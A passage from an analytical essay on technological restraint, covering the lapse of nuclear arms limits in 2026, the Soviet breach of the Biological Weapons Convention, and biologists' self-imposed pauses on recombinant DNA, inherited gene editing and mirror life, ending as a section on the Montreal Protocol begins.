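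Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American reply. For the first time since the early 1970s, no binding agreement limits the two arsenals. The American government wants a new one that includes China. By December no negotiations had begun, although the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the promise "useful but woefully insufficient", partly because the five nuclear-weapon states have held a similar dialogue since 2010 without tangible results.

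Usable stockpiles had already begun to grow before the treaty expired. Kristensen and Korda estimate that they rose by about 130 warheads during 2025, to 9,745. The world total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads faster than countries are adding new ones. China's arsenal is growing fastest, from about 600 to 620 warheads in a year. China could have as many long-range land-based missiles as Russia or the United States by about 2030, though far fewer warheads. SIPRI expects Russia and the United States to deploy more warheads too, which both could do fairly quickly by loading them onto existing missiles.

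Such a sudden increase would give neither side a decisive lead as long as the other's submarines could survive an attack and retaliate. This is one reason the end of the limits need not cause panic. A missile shield would weaken this argument if it worked, and the United States is now planning one, the Golden Dome, at an estimated cost of $1.2 trillion.

The NPT's review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, for the third time in a row. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes this mainly to a paragraph on Iran's breaches of the treaty. Russia, China and Iran then blocked a text that dealt only with procedure. The conference president called the failure "disastrous for this regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). But the treaty still binds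 its members without an agreed document, and no country left after the two earlier failures. Withdrawals or new weapons programmes would be much stronger evidence that the treaty is collapsing.

Iran may provide one or the other. It is a party to the NPT, and by 2025 it had enriched uranium close to weapons grade. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Nuclear sites came under attack again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Fighting resumed in July after a ceasefire in April, and the war has not ended.

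The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known working enrichment plants. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that Iran has not since let inspectors into the bombed sites or said what became of its highly enriched uranium. The strikes set back Iran's production of enriched uranium but left outsiders much less sure where the existing stock is. They may also have strengthened Iran's wish for a bomb. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq responded with a larger, secret programme.

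No country had openly resumed nuclear explosions by October 2026, but the test moratorium looked weaker than at any time since the 1990s. In late 2025 President Donald Trump ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, found the order unclear, since it might have meant explosions or only missile flights. Russia threatened to test as well. Then the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test in June 2020 with a yield of 10 tons, less than a thousandth of the Hiroshima bomb's. China denies it, and the Arms Control Association calls the seismic data inconclusive.

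Such small tests are hard to distinguish from other explosions or earthquakes, and inspectors cannot visit the site because the 1996 treaty is not in force. The importance of these tests depends on what a country could learn from them. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), an American official in October repeated an assessment that secret Russian tests could help to improve short-range weapons. The American mission to the United Nations called the norm against testing "an illusion". Suspicions that no one can confirm or rule out may therefore end the moratorium, even if no country has gained much by cheating.

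### Restraint or hierarchy

Much of the pressure that holds back the spread of nuclear weapons comes from countries that keep their own. The United States used threats to stop weapons programs in South Korea and Taiwan while it had tens of thousands of warheads. Israel, which has nuclear weapons and has never joined the NPT, bombed Iran for coming close to building them. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its main rule at American urging, though India had built its bombs outside the treaty. All nine nuclear countries are improving their arsenals, and most other members of the treaty are not satisfied with how the five nuclear countries in it have kept their promise to disarm.

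The objection is largely right about the superpowers, which gave up little by stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The record on preventing their spread is therefore weak evidence that equal competitors can agree to restrain themselves. The superpowers' limits on their own arsenals are a closer test. New kinds of weapons undermined some of those limits, which have now lapsed.

Argentina and Brazil agreed to inspect each other's nuclear sites even though they were rivals. Both ran secret enrichment projects in the 1970s and 1980s, and each suspected the other of wanting a bomb. As elected governments replaced military ones, the presidents began visiting each other's nuclear plants. In 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency in which each country's inspectors check the other's sites. Neither country had nuclear weapons to protect or a dominant position over the other.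 Their rivalry had eased by then, which made agreement easier, but the inspections have continued for more than thirty years.

A hierarchy can also be stable if the strongest countries keep enforcing it together, as Washington and Moscow often did during the Cold War. But in March 2024 Russia, which was receiving North Korean shells for the war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the United Nations panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea.

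## The ban on biological weapons and the secret Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons, and it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to write it, then violated it on a huge scale until the Soviet state collapsed, and for years nobody could prove the cheating. Yet the United States never went back to making biological weapons, and the convention is still in force, which suggests that competition does not always undo restraint.

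### Why the United States gave them up

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme, whatever other countries did. His order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), published by the Office of the Historian, required officials to stop using the phrase "chemical and biological warfare" and to treat the two separately. Nixon kept chemical weapons for retaliation but limited biological work to research and defence. The army destroyed its biological stocks over the next few years.

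The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, points out that neither Nixon nor Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, mentions the decision in his memoirs. The usual explanation begins with doubts about the weapon's military value. Disease acts slowly and unpredictably and may spread to the attacker's own side, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. American planners also had reason to fear that poorer countries would adopt biological weapons as a cheap way to counter American nuclear weapons. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, finds this motive plausible and adds another, the criticism of American herbicide use in Vietnam.

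The same review complicates the first reason. Secret American trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a large scale, so the renunciation sent other countries a "misleading" message that the weapons had little military use. Both claims can be true, since a weapon that could kill a great many people might add little to an arsenal of thousands of nuclear warheads but add a great deal to the forces of a country that had none.

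### A treaty without inspectors

Britain, which had already given up its own biological weapons, proposed a treaty to ban them separately from chemical ones. The Soviet Union resisted until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. Leitenberg notes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the two superpowers removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspection. The convention that took effect in March 1975 forbids countries to develop, make, stockpile, acquire or transfer biological weapons. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

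Inspection would have been difficult in any case. The convention allows work on vaccines and other protection, and a laboratory that studies a disease to defend against it can look much like one that is developing it as a weapon. Battleships were easier to monitor in the 1920s because an observer could count them without having to judge their purpose.

### Why Moscow did the opposite

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, is the fullest account of the secret Soviet programme. It draws mainly on interviews with former scientists and on Soviet, American and British documents. The papers that would explain the original Soviet decision are still secret, so accounts of the reasons for it are reconstructions.

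The programme began in 1928, and by the late 1960s it was doing badly. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports one scientist's claim that the military command considered closing it. Most senior officers had come to think that nuclear weapons were far superior to biological ones. Soviet biology was also weak, because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics.

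Yuri Ovchinnikov, a talented chemist with access to the Soviet leadership, rescued the programme. He feared that Soviet biology was falling hopelessly behind the West's. Colleagues credited him with saying that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The remark may be apocryphal, but almost all the former scientists agreed that he was the most influential advocate. His main ally in the army was General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the biological weapons programme for years. Around the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the convention, its leaders approved a massive expansion of the programme.

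Many of the people involved also believed, or were told, that the Americans were cheating. The KGB told scientists in the secret laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres. Its leader complained that the visit was superficial. Opening one site could not rule out that the work had moved elsewhere.

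American agencies had encouraged that story. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Moscow false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its biological programme. According to Leitenberg, the White House and the CIA learned of the operation only in early 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) quotes the two historians as writing that the false belief in a continuing American programme "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. Leitenberg is more cautious in his own summary, because the Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention it and Soviet intelligence never found an American site where the work could be going on.

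If some Soviet officials sincerely believed that the United States had a secret programme, they thought they were responding to an American violation of the ban. Inspections might have helped the United States prove that it had stopped.

The programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities, spread across three ministries and Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian organisation. At least seven or eight plants were ready to begin mass production if a major war seemed likely. Soviet officials classified the biological programme more highly than the nuclear one, because a treaty banned biological weapons but none banned Soviet nuclear weapons.

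### Suspicion without proof

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, began to die of anthrax. At least 68 died, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of declassified American documents. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. That October a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident. American analysts then rechecked satellite images from the spring and found what looked like roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military compound in the city.

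The analysts suspected the truth within a year but could not prove it. A declassified *Intelligence Assessment* from early 1980, in the Office of the Historian's collection, found a "high probability" that the site had an active weapons programme. The State Department dissented. It accepted that weapons stocks were involved in the accident but saw too little evidence that the site was still producing them.

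Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-time advocate of a ban, was more sceptical, with some reason. Most of the intelligence was second-hand, and an American academic living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual. The Reagan administration's other main accusation, that Soviet allies were using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, turned out to be unsubstantiated. In 1988 Soviet scientists brought autopsy data to the United States, and Meselson called the meat explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what was known about anthrax. He got permission to investigate in Sverdlovsk only in 1992. His team's study, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military facility, and traced the outbreak to anthrax that had escaped from it.

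Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989 and became the first inside witness to reach the West. Internal Soviet papers published by Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, show that the foreign ministry reacted in January 1990 by suggesting that Moscow share some information with the Americans. Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected that this would contradict every earlier statement that the Soviet Union had never had biological weapons, and the foreign ministry backed down the next day.

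On 14 May the American and British ambassadors delivered a formal protest. In August the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, met his American counterpart with talking points that included "We have no biological weapons." Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which Western leaders and officials pressed Moscow to close the programme. He is certain from the Politburo's papers that Mikhail Gorbachev, who was then agreeing to deep cuts in other weapons, knew of the programme and repeatedly denied it.

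Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, ended the denials for a time. In February 1992 he told President George Bush that the American accusations were right, and in May he said so in public. Another defector, former Biopreparat deputy director Kanatjan Alibekov, then revealed a programme larger than American intelligence had alleged. That September Russia agreed to open its military laboratories to American and British visitors, but talks on access had failed by 1996. In 2016 Zilinskas found that the laboratories were still closed to outsiders. By then Russian officials were again saying that the Soviet work was purely defensive, and nobody outside Russia knows whether all of it has stopped.

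### What the cheating gained

Carus (2014), reviewing the history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, calls the Soviet violation of the ban possibly the most serious arms control failure of the Cold War. The known military gain was small. According to Leitenberg, the aircraft meant to deliver the weapons could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska, and there is no evidence of a biological warhead for intercontinental missiles. Soviet forces could have attacked Europe with biological weapons, but they could already do that with nuclear weapons. Carus finds it hard to believe that such a large programme produced so little, and he stresses that outsiders know almost nothing about how the Soviet military planned to use it, so the true capability may have been greater.

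Secrecy also limited the programme's value in peacetime. A government cannot deter an enemy or win concessions with a weapon it denies having. The weapons would have been useful only in a major war, and most senior Soviet officers expected nuclear weapons to decide such a war.

Restraint is much easier to sustain when cheating brings only a small gain, even if detection is slow. In the earlier example of a repeated game, undetected cheating brought 5 per period against 3 for joint restraint, and the rival had to respond within six periods for restraint to hold. If undetected cheating brings only 3.1, the rival can take up to 28 periods to respond. If it brings less than 3, a country does best to hold back even if its rival would never find out. American leaders in 1969 seem to have judged that cheating would bring them less than restraint, since they ended their biological weapons programme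 before there was any treaty.

The Soviet decision shows a limit of this reasoning, because the game counts only the payoffs to whole countries. The weapon did little for the Soviet Union, but it did a great deal for Ovchinnikov, who wanted money and modern laboratories for biology, and for Smirnov, who wanted to save his programme. Their self-interest kept a technology going, whereas in the cases that Mokyr collected, people with something to lose blocked a new one.

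### Low value or good luck

One explanation for the ban's survival is that countries with better weapons lost little by keeping it. Another is that it survived through ignorance and luck, because the Americans learned the scale of the Soviet cheating only as the Cold War was ending, when they had no reason to respond with biological weapons of their own.

American policy in the 1980s is a partial test of whether a country will keep to a ban when it believes its rival is cheating. The Reagan administration publicly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention while the rivalry was still intense, but it did not resume making biological weapons. It did resume making chemical weapons in 1987, after a halt of 18 years, and cited the Soviet chemical arsenal as justification. The American military saw a use for chemical weapons on a European battlefield and had never seen a comparable use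 for biological ones.

The comparison favours the explanation of low value, but not conclusively, because no treaty then prohibited making chemical weapons and nobody doubted that the Soviet Union had them. If a Soviet biological programme with dozens of facilities had been proven in 1980 instead of 1990, an American president would have faced far more pressure. The convention probably avoided that crisis because the United States did not know the programme's extent.

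Luck also mattered after 1991, when thousands of Soviet weapons scientists faced poverty. Leitenberg reports that no more than a handful of Russian biologists moved to countries suspected of seeking biological weapons, and that none of them had worked in the Soviet programme.

Biological weapons had little value to the superpowers, but they could still appeal to governments without a large nuclear arsenal. Iraq made them before the Gulf War of 1991, and South Africa's apartheid government ran a smaller secret programme. The case is therefore good evidence for the modest claim that restraint holds more easily when a weapon adds little to what a country already has. It is much weaker evidence that countries would hold back from a technology that promises a decisive advantage.

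### The convention in 2026

The convention has 189 parties, according to Prior's *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (2026), but no means of checking whether they comply. Negotiators spent six years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would miss cheaters while exposing the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. Their objection is close to the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the United Nations that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system.

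The current talks take place in a working group that covers seven subjects, including verification, and is due to report to a review conference in 2027. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that governments made progress at the August session on a system for reviewing new science but were still divided over controls on the transfer of materials and technology, with five days of negotiation left. The last session opened on 7 December. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the delegates that the convention had no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess scientific developments, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

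The UN secretary-general can investigate alleged use of biological weapons but has no power to search for hidden programmes. Even the procedure for investigating use is disputed. In October, Russia and 17 other countries asked for a review of it, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), a Russian state media report.

Guterres also warned that AI and advances in biotechnology make the means to develop biological weapons easier to obtain. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that measures to strengthen the convention must cover AI-enabled risks as well as threats to agriculture and equipment. For a nuclear power, lower cost alone changes little, because money was never the main reason to abstain. Greater reliability would matter more. Carus observes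 that living organisms gain and lose traits unexpectedly, which makes them poorly suited to a weapon that must be predictable. If biologists learn to control this, one reason for the weapon's low value will weaken.

Lower cost matters most to those who have no better weapon. It could bring a biological programme within reach of small states and eventually private groups, in line with Bostrom's argument about ever weaker defectors. A private group has no nuclear arsenal to make biological weapons redundant, and it may have no territory to retaliate against. Its programme would also be harder to find than the Soviet one, which Western governments failed to expose for more than a decade although it occupied dozens of institutes and factories.

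## Pauses by biologists: recombinant DNA, inherited gene editing and mirror life

In February 1975, a month before the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, about 140 researchers met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to end a pause in their own experiments. Governments had negotiated the convention, but individual scientists organised this meeting, as Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*. Biologists have since tried to hold back two more techniques, editing genes that children inherit and creating "mirror" organisms. In all three cases scientists called for restraint without a worldwide treaty to support them, so they had to rely mainly on colleagues' disapproval of anyone who went ahead, on research funders and, for gene editing, on national laws and a European treaty.

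### Recombinant DNA

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. If they put it into bacteria, the bacteria copy it as they multiply.

Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, was the first person to give up such an experiment. In 1971 she planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack objected that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people. Mertz dropped the plan, and Berg, who at first saw no danger, held off as well.

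Other scientists carried on. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, got bacteria to copy recombinant DNA in 1973, at first using only pieces from related bacteria. Later that year they and John Morrow, another of Berg's students, did the same with frog DNA, the first animal DNA cloned in bacteria. Morrow had chosen frog DNA partly because it seemed much less dangerous than a tumour virus. Berg heard about the experiment only when it was finished, and was upset that his group had lost the credit for cloning genes first. Berg's leading laboratory had held back alone and lost its lead within about two years, which broadly fits the argument against lasting slowdowns.

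The next pause was collective. On 26 July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in *Science* titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists throughout the world to postpone two types of experiment until they had assessed the hazards or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. For work with other animal DNA, they advised caution but not a halt. They also called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that nobody had demonstrated the potential danger that worried them, and that some worthwhile experiments would be delayed or perhaps never happen.

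Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to Berg (2004) in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this means only that no violation has come to light. The Asilomar meeting ended the pause after seven months. Participants agreed instead that researchers should plan every experiment with containment in mind and match the precautions to the estimated risk (*Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*). They still ruled out a few experiments.

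On 23 June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, turned these principles into detailed guidelines. They set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to laboratories with airlocks and protective clothing. Scientists who ignored the guidelines risked losing their NIH money. Canada and several western European countries agreed to follow them. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, the NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, preferred guidelines to a law partly because he could revise them more easily. Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research, but none passed.

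In January 1979 the NIH relaxed its rules for work with *E. coli*, because none of the experiments had done any harm. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and some were part of the curriculum in good high schools, according to *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995).

The pause itself halted two types of experiment for seven months. The rules that followed were probably a greater burden. Several teams were racing to clone the human insulin gene so that bacteria could make insulin for diabetics, and the rules required them to do this in the strictest kind of laboratory. A Harvard team went to Britain to use one. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in 1976, avoided the rules by building an artificial gene from chemicals, and won the race in 1978. Yi argues that the outcome might have been different without Asilomar. Patients probably lost little time,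 since Berg and Singer recall that unexpected technical difficulties delayed the first products anyway.

With hindsight, the pause did not prevent a disaster. Scientists have since done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments, and Berg knew of no documented harm to public health. He thought the real gain was public trust, which helped scientists avoid restrictive laws. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) recounts that he didn't want to say whether he regretted having raised the alarm.

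### Weapons, ethics and patents

Some critics objected to scientists writing their own rules. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff saw a conflict of interest in letting the NIH both fund and regulate the research. The organisers of Asilomar considered Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control the research, but did not invite him. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by excluding two subjects from discussion, the genetic engineering of humans and the military use of the technique.

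Berg and Singer replied that the organisers had deliberately left out ethics because time was short and the applications were speculative. This is a fair defence for human genetic engineering, which was decades away, but a much weaker one for weapons. According to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025), Soviet leaders had approved the expansion of their secret biological weapons programme about three years before the Asilomar conference, and members of the "affable" Soviet delegation there were involved in it.

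The pause also did not address scientists' financial interests. In November 1974, four months after Cohen and Boyer signed the letter, Stanford applied for a patent on their technique. Berg feared that publicity about the patent would derail the safety discussion, and most people at Asilomar did not know about it. Cobb thinks that if they had known about the application, self-regulation would have looked like a way for scientists to get rich quickly.

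Stanford argued that the patent would make the research safer because the university could require licensees to follow the NIH guidelines. Yi finds little evidence that this worked. In early 1977 a researcher in San Francisco who was trying to clone the rat insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The group kept working with the results after discovering the breach but eventually destroyed them. An observer who spent three months in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that to the young scientists there "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

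Commercial competition therefore made scientists less careful about the rules. But evidence that the experiments were safe also grew in those years, so the prospect of profit only partly explains why restraint weakened.

### Inherited gene editing

Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen place inside a living cell. Doctors can edit a sick child's blood cells without affecting that child's future children. But an edit to an embryo can reach nearly every cell of the person who grows from it, including eggs or sperm, and so pass to later generations. Inherited gene editing became realistic after 2012, when biologists developed CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise editing tool.

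The debate began much as it had in the 1970s, with informal discussions, a published call for a ban on certain uses, and a large conference, as *Trust in Science* describes. At the first international summit on human genome editing, in December 2015, the organising committee supported laboratory research but opposed using edited embryos to start a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety issues and there was broad agreement in favour. In 2017 the US national academies reported that inherited editing might one day be acceptable for certain serious diseases. They did not recommend going ahead immediately, but they did not call for a moratorium either, as *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* notes, and a scientist eager to be first could take some encouragement from that.

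Many countries had already passed laws against inherited gene editing. In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues counted 75 countries that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of which allowed exceptions, and found none that expressly permitted it. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997, which more than two dozen European countries have ratified, also forbids attempts to change the genes of a person's descendants. The United States has no criminal ban, but since 2015 Congress has attached a clause to spending laws that stops the drug regulator from considering any application for a trial. In 2018 China had official rules against the practice but no specific criminal penalty.

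In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He said he wanted to make them resistant to HIV, which their father had. The medical case was poor, because fertility clinics could already reliably prevent fathers from passing the virus to their children.

The announcement came just before the second summit, in Hong Kong. The summit's organisers called it "deeply disturbing" and the work irresponsible. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the experiment, and He Jiankui's university dismissed him. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen found that he and two colleagues had forged ethical approval documents. It convicted him of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. By then a third edited child had been born. In 2021 China made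 implanting an edited embryo a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison.

The reaction probably discouraged imitators. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, announced in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos for implantation, but he did not go ahead after Russia's health ministry called it premature. No other scientist is known to have produced an edited baby. But professional norms failed to stop the first attempt. Several American scientists had heard about the plan or the pregnancy beforehand, and none of them alerted the authorities. The world found out when it did largely because He Jiankui wanted recognition. A clinic that wanted customers rather than recognition could keep its work secret, and so could the parents.

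In 2004 Berg doubted that the Asilomar model would work for inherited editing, because of the economic interests involved and religious and ethical disagreements that no risk assessment could settle. In 2019 he still joined 17 other scientists and ethicists in calling for a worldwide moratorium, perhaps for five years, after which each country could decide for itself. Governments did not adopt one. The third summit, in 2023, again concluded that inherited editing was unacceptable at that time.

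### Companies and embryo editing in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represent gene therapy researchers and companies, called for a ten-year international moratorium on inherited gene editing. Many of their members treat living patients, which is legal and already profitable for some. Another scandal over edited babies could hurt these members, so the companies have a commercial interest in restraint.

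Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced in October 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. According to *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026), the New York startup Origin Genomics hopes to prove that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Its founder, Cathy Tie, is testing the technology in cells.

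The science has also improved. In June 2026 researchers reported editing human embryos at the single-cell stage, which worried other scientists (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*). The researchers used base editing, which is often better than earlier CRISPR methods, according to The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026). A year earlier, doctors had used base editing to treat a baby with a potentially lethal genetic disorder.

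Such treatments may increase the demand for inherited editing. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* points out that patients whose own disease has been treated can still pass the mutation to their children. Most couples in that position can instead create several embryos and choose one without the mutation. Only a few couples cannot produce a healthy embryo. A company that wanted a large market would therefore have to prevent single-gene diseases and also offer something else, such as a lower risk of common illnesses.

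American science agencies have little power over this work. Since 1996 Congress has barred federal money for research that harms or destroys human embryos, so the NIH cannot threaten to withdraw a grant as it could in 1976. Private investors fund the work, and the main obstacle for companies is the law.

A company can look for a country with more favourable rules. In 2024 South Africa published research guidelines that set conditions for inherited editing, and lawyers disagree about whether the country's health legislation forbids it. *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law*, a study of that dispute, argues that decisions in this field have often depended more on people reading, or misreading, legal texts to advance a political position than on sustained ethical debate. China, by contrast, restated its opposition to clinical use in new ethical guidelines in 2024. The American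 clause is also less secure than an ordinary statute, because Congress has to keep renewing it.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses mostly one form of each. A mirror organism would consist entirely of the opposite forms, some of which chemists can make. No such organism exists, but scientists might be able to create one in the next ten to 30 years, according to RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026).

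In December 2024 Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, and 37 other scientists recommended in *Science* that nobody create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life, unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also recommended that funders refuse to support the attempt. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might escape the defences of people, animals and plants. Natural predators might not control them either. Some of the scientists had a stake in the research, including Adamala, who had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up.

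CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that scientists around the world soon took up the subject. In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference, and one of the statements they published rejected the idea that mirror life is inevitable. Each statement needed support from only a tenth of the participants, so most of them may not have agreed with it. Further meetings followed in Paris and Manchester, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium.

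By 2025 the synthetic biologist John Glass could say that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. Ireland (2026), in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*, quotes the remark but adds that preventing mirror life is proving harder than one might expect. Mirror-image molecules could make useful medicines, partly because the body breaks them down slowly. It is hard to decide where research should stop, because the tools that would make these molecules cheaply, especially a mirror version of the cell's protein-making machinery, would also bring scientists closer to making a mirror organism.

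Ting Zhu, a biologist at Westlake University in Hangzhou whose group makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 against stopping research on such molecules. Zhu thinks a mirror organism is still a very distant prospect. Others doubt that mirror bacteria could thrive on food from ordinary organisms, though Adamala and colleagues think some could. So the disagreement is mostly about how much useful chemistry to give up for a wider safety margin. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) describes the proposals as ranging from heavy restrictions to a ban.

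### What made the pauses easier or harder to keep

| | Recombinant DNA | Inherited gene editing | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the field | Small in 1974 | Large, because many laboratories and clinics have some of the skills | Very small |
| Funders' leverage | Strong, because the NIH paid for most American work | Weak in the United States, where private money pays | Probably strong while research depends on grants |
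| Reward for being first | Scientific credit, and soon patents | Fame, and possibly paying customers | Scientific credit; most of the medical value is in the molecules |
| When the pause would end | After a hazard assessment and a planned meeting | When it is safe and there is broad agreement (2015), or after ten years (the 2025 proposal) | If compelling evidence shows that the danger is not extraordinary |

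The recombinant DNA pause was the least demanding of the three. The scientists who joined it knew that a meeting would review it within months, and experiments could answer much of the question that had prompted it. A scientist who cheated would have gained a few months' lead and risked their reputation. By contrast, no experiment can establish that society broadly agrees to inherited gene editing, so a company that wants to proceed cannot know what would satisfy its critics. A fixed ten-year pause is clearer, but it can run out before anyone has settled the safety question. The most direct evidence about the danger of mirror life would come from making the organism, which is what scientists have warned against.

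The number of laboratories able to break a pause matters most when a single violation would be disastrous. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance of breaking it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that the pause holds for ten years is 74 per cent with three such laboratories and 13 per cent with 20. One edited baby does not make the next one any more harmful, so a norm against inherited gene editing can survive a violation, as it did after 2018. If the warning about mirror bacteria is right, a single release could be irreversible, and punishing the person responsible would not help.

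Cobb concludes that a technology should be debated before it becomes a commercial reality, and that by the time large financial interests are involved it is too late to do much. The first two cases partly support this. Researchers kept to the 1974 pause while gene cloning had no products, and some grew careless about the rules once they were racing to produce insulin. Restraint on inherited gene editing has held better than Cobb's conclusion would suggest, given that fertility clinics are a large business and the tools have been cheap for more than a decade. Laws and the fear of prison may explain why.

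Mirror life is the clearest case of scientists holding back before there was money to be made, but it is also the least tested. Nobody can yet build a mirror organism, so the only people who have given anything up are the few scientists who stopped working towards one. If mirror-image drugs succeed, companies will have good reason to make the underlying tools cheaper and more widely available, and many more laboratories may eventually be able to attempt a mirror organism than the few that could try today.

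## Ozone-destroying chemicals and the Montreal Protocol

In 1987 chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were a profitable product. Manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, propel sprays, clean circuit boards and fill the bubbles in plastic foam. A country or company that kept selling them after others had stopped could expect to gain customers. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments still ended almost all production worldwide by 2010. Unlike the biologists' pauses, which mostly concerned work that had not yet made money, the protocol took an established product off the market.

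The agreement ended the use of a group of chemicals but did not slow technological progress in general. Refrigerators kept improving, and chemical companies probably did more research than they otherwise would have because they needed replacements.

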